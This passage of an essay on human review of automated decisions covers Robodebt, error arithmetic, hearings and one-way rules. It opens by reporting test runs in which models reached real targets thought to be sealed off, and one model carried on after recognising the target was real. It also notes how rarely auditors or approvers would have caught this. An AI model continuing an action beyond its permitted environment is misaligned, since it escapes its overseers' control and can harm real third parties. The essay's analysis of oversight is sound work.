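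The earliest incident was in April, but nobody noticed until July, when Anthropic reviewed its old tests because OpenAI had disclosed a similar accident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. The incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 3,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 12% chance of seeing any of the six.

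Someone approving each of the model's actions might well have let them through, because she too would have believed that the environment was sealed off. Checking the internet connection once before the tests began would have protected every run. However, Anthropic thinks that in one incident a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths to which the model went, that this was no longer just a test. The three models also reacted differently. One recognised that its target was real and carried on, one suspected this but then convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. A reviewer could therefore have helped, but only if she was willing to doubt what the designers had told her.

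### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases with a rule that is wrong for 2% of them, perhaps everyone who changed jobs during the year. The agency wrongs 2,000 people in the same way. If reviewers decide the cases instead and each errs independently 2% of the time, they wrong about as many people, but the errors don't fall on one particular group.

| How the errors arise in 100,000 cases | People wronged | What repairs the decisions |
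|---|---|---|
| The rule is wrong for 2% of cases | 2,000 | One correction, if the agency applies it to everyone |
| Reviewers err independently 2% of the time | Usually 1,900 to 2,100 | A separate appeal for each person |
| The rule has a 2% chance of being wrong for everyone | Nobody or 100,000 | One correction, if the agency applies it to everyone |

If one in ten of the wronged people appeals and every appeal succeeds, the reviewers' mistakes leave 1,800 people without a remedy. Rules have an advantage here, because a single successful appeal against a faulty rule could help all 2,000 people, but only if somebody notices the pattern. A faulty rule also does more damage the longer it runs. At 20,000 cases a week, a 2% error rate wrongs 2,000 people in five weeks and 20,800 in a year.

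The rule that might be wrong for everyone also treats 2,000 people wrongly on average, but if it is wrong, it treats all 100,000 wrongly. Robodebt was closer to this case, since by January 2017, 76% of the people in its online phase had debts based on averaged income. An agency that can't rule out such an error should try a new rule on a few hundred cases and check the results before using it on the rest.

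Robodebt also shows why one correction may not be enough. The tribunal kept identifying the shared error, but the department treated each decision as a problem with a single case. The Commission recommended setting up a system to identify tribunal decisions with wider implications, and publishing important ones. The government could cancel the debts all at once, but it can't compensate people for lost savings or illness that way, because their losses differ. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments that require an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

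Human reviewers don't err independently either, since they may share the same training or prejudices. Their shared errors are harder to correct than software errors because nobody can simply rewrite the rule behind them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's remark that the system was "extremely rigid" and would keep applying its coded rules until people changed them. That rigidity prolonged the mistake, but it also meant that people could end it by changing the rule.

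### Irreversible harm and high stakes

The usual reason to have a person decide beforehand is that the harm can't be undone afterwards. The refund manager's formula accounts for this. If a wrong action costs €1,000 but the company can later recover €950, preventing it saves only €50. If the company can recover nothing, preventing it saves the full €1,000, so a review is worthwhile even when the probability of a wrong action is one-twentieth as high.

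When a loss would be permanent, catching an error is more valuable, but the reviewer is no more likely to catch it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a command that deletes a database doesn't become easier to recognise when the data can't be recovered. A backup would protect the database better than a tired reviewer. A reviewer's approval matters most where no backup is possible, as when a landlord evicts a tenant, and where the reviewer can get information the system lacks.

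Organisations can also misjudge what is reversible. The government can cancel a debt notice and refund the money, but it can't always undo the harm the notice caused. Some people who received Robodebt notices died by suicide, and Beach wrote that no amount of money could make up for the suffering. An agency that only asks whether it can reverse its own decision will miss the harm people suffer while they wait.

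High stakes are a weaker reason to require a human decision than they seem, because higher stakes are also a reason to prefer a machine if it makes fewer mistakes than a person. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

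Someone could reply that the person is there to check the machine, not to replace it. But a reviewer can also overrule correct decisions. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. If she also overrules 2% of its correct decisions, the errors rise from 1% to about 2.5%:

0.5 × 1% + 2% × 99% ≈ 2.5%

To reduce the number of errors, the reviewer must overrule fewer than one in 198 correct decisions. This threshold is the same whether each error costs €100 or €1 million, because higher stakes increase the harm she prevents and the harm she causes by the same factor.

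The answer changes if one kind of error is much worse than the other. A doctor who wrongly postpones an operation usually does less harm than a surgical robot that cuts the wrong artery, so it may be worth letting her stop the robot even if she often does so unnecessarily. High stakes therefore justify human review mainly where stopping the system does little harm.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from how flawed human decisions are, because they think such arguments overlook the moral and emotional considerations involved in deciding about people. This is a fair warning against counting only the errors that are easy to count. For example, a caseworker's decision to give a grieving tenant another month may look like an error in the data. But the objection is a reason to have a human reviewer only if she is allowed to show such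 mercy, and many agencies would count it against her.

### Novel cases and contested values

A better reason for a person to decide a case is that it is new. A rule reflects the cases its authors thought of, but a person who meets a new kind of case can ask questions, consult somebody or go back to the rule's purpose. This improves the result if she can learn something new, but she is guessing too if she has only the score that the machine used.

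A system can escalate a new case only if it can detect that the case is new. Robodebt's software could not detect that a woman had lost her job in December, so it treated her case as ordinary. Agencies can reduce this problem by letting the affected person send her own case to an official, since she usually knows what makes it unusual. Once officials have decided twenty similar cases, the agency can often turn their decisions into a rule, which frees the officials to decide new kinds of cases.

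Values raise a different problem. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software for deciding which households get humanitarian aid first when there isn't enough for everyone. More data can't settle how much a child's hunger should count against an old man's illness. But if aid workers decide each case, two families in the same position may get different answers because their aid workers weigh these needs differently. Nowak also points out that people tend to favour their own group.

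Contested values are therefore mainly a reason for people to choose the rule openly and apply it consistently. Requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in public before using it, as Green demands, addresses contested values better than adding a reviewer at the end of the process. A person should still decide the case when two values the rule recognises conflict in a way the people who wrote it hadn't considered, and should record the reasons so that others can disagree with them.

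Replacing the software with people wouldn't necessarily be fairer. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those it should have reached. The government's geographic alternatives would have missed more, between 55% and 67%. A calibrated means test would have missed about 37%, but it required a national register that Togo didn't have.

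### The claim to be heard by a person

Suppose a benefits agency's software correctly refuses a woman's claim. She may still feel wronged if nobody listened to her. One argument for a human decision is that officials who exercise power over her owe her reasons, and that a text alone is not enough because someone must take responsibility for the reasons and be able to change their mind in response to what she says. A person can also understand what it means to lose the rent money. On this view, a hearing is part of treating her with respect, even if it never changes the result.

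A hearing also has a practical purpose, because people know things about their own lives that no database contains. Under Robodebt, people often had to contest a debt after the department had already raised it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the same court let the government stop disability payments before a hearing. Under its test, a hearing is largely a way to get the answer right. Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards against the government's interests, including cost.

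According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all supported some form of a right to have a person involved. Here, the right means that a person with final authority can review an important decision made by an algorithm. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a similar right to people whom a company turns down through an automated decision made under one of the article's exceptions.

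The legal scholar Aziz Huq asked in 2020 whether people should have a right to human decisions from their government, a question that The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up again. Huq thinks that worries about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination usually call instead for what he terms a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". People could enforce this right in court, and it concerns how well the system works rather than who or what makes the decision.

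Robodebt gives Huq considerable support. A right to a sound calculation would have defeated averaging for everyone, while an officer assigned under a right to a human decision might have just repeated the averaged figure. But a person can't easily enforce the right Huq proposes alone. A woman with a wrong debt can explain when she lost her job, but she can't show how often the software is wrong about other people, so she needs someone else to test the system. The Commission recommended that departments publish their algorithms for independent scrutiny and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted a clear way for people to seek review. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

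Even an accurate system may not satisfy someone who wants to be heard. If a system gives people like her a 10% chance of committing fraud, and one in ten of them does, its scores for that group are well calibrated. She can still reasonably object that she is among the nine in ten who do not, and that nobody asked for her side.

An agency can also have a person sign off on a case without giving the claimant a real hearing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each draft, and the state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed, she would revise the ruling and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations could help the agency find faults in the tool, but they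 might also discourage referees from disagreeing. A person would sign each ruling, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a long transcript. The plan would therefore do little to improve accuracy, and it would satisfy the duty to hear the claimant only formally.

This right is best reserved for people who face a serious loss and ask for a person to hear their case. Most people whose claims the machine grants will not want a hearing. The official should have enough time to listen and the authority to change the outcome. These hearings are worth paying for even if they change few decisions, but the agency shouldn't cite them as evidence that its software is safe.

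### Plans, delays and one-way rules

Organisations can keep a person involved in individual cases by asking her to approve a plan before the agent starts, rather than every step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so people do use this chance to disagree. But the plan must mention whatever could do harm, and the plan that ministers approved for Robodebt left out income averaging. Software can also stop the agent when it tries to go beyond the plan, for instance by emailing someone the plan didn't name.

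A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to object without anyone having to read every case. It works well if they know about the action and can easily stop it. Robodebt gave people on benefits 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began withholding money from their payments. But the department often wrote to former recipients at old addresses. If only 40% of people respond, as in the pilots, a delay can protect at most 40% of them. If someone doesn't respond and may not have received the message, the agency should wait until an official has tried to reach her. An agency can more safely treat silence as consent when a backup or a quick refund is available.

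A one-way rule lets the machine make one kind of decision by itself and reserves the other for people. Nowak's humanitarian software may put households in a queue for a person to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects households from being wrongly rejected by the software, the error that would hurt them most. It also saves people from having to confirm grants that no one disputes. Nowak trained the software on synthetic data and compared its household scores with four household surveys, but neither step shows how aid workers would use the queue.

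When money is short, the rule gives less protection than it appears to. If there is aid for 1,000 households and 5,000 are in the queue, the household in last place will get nothing, even though no machine has rejected it. An aid agency could have staff read a few randomly chosen cases from the bottom of the list each week, and limit how long any household can wait for a human decision. The refund shop doesn't have this problem, because paying one customer doesn't use up another customer's refund.

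Reviewers may also learn that they receive only the cases the agent flags as doubtful. A clerk who sees only doubtful claims could start refusing them by habit, and the shop's refusals would then be automatic, though recorded as her decisions. The manager can mix in some claims that the agent would have paid, without telling her which ones.

A machine should decide a case alone only when the outcome it chooses is the one where a mistake would do less harm. It can reasonably grant refunds, for example, but a person should decide whether to refuse them. For firearms licences, the machine may refuse but a person should approve, because a wrongly refused applicant can appeal, while a wrongly issued licence could lead to a death. The AI Act similarly requires two people to check a biometric identification only when the system reports a match.

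Under a one-way rule, Robodebt's software could have cleared everyone whose records matched and sent the rest to an officer. The government wanted to examine 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. But the Commission thought the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money, so the department could have kept choosing the 20,000 strongest cases each year and left the others alone.
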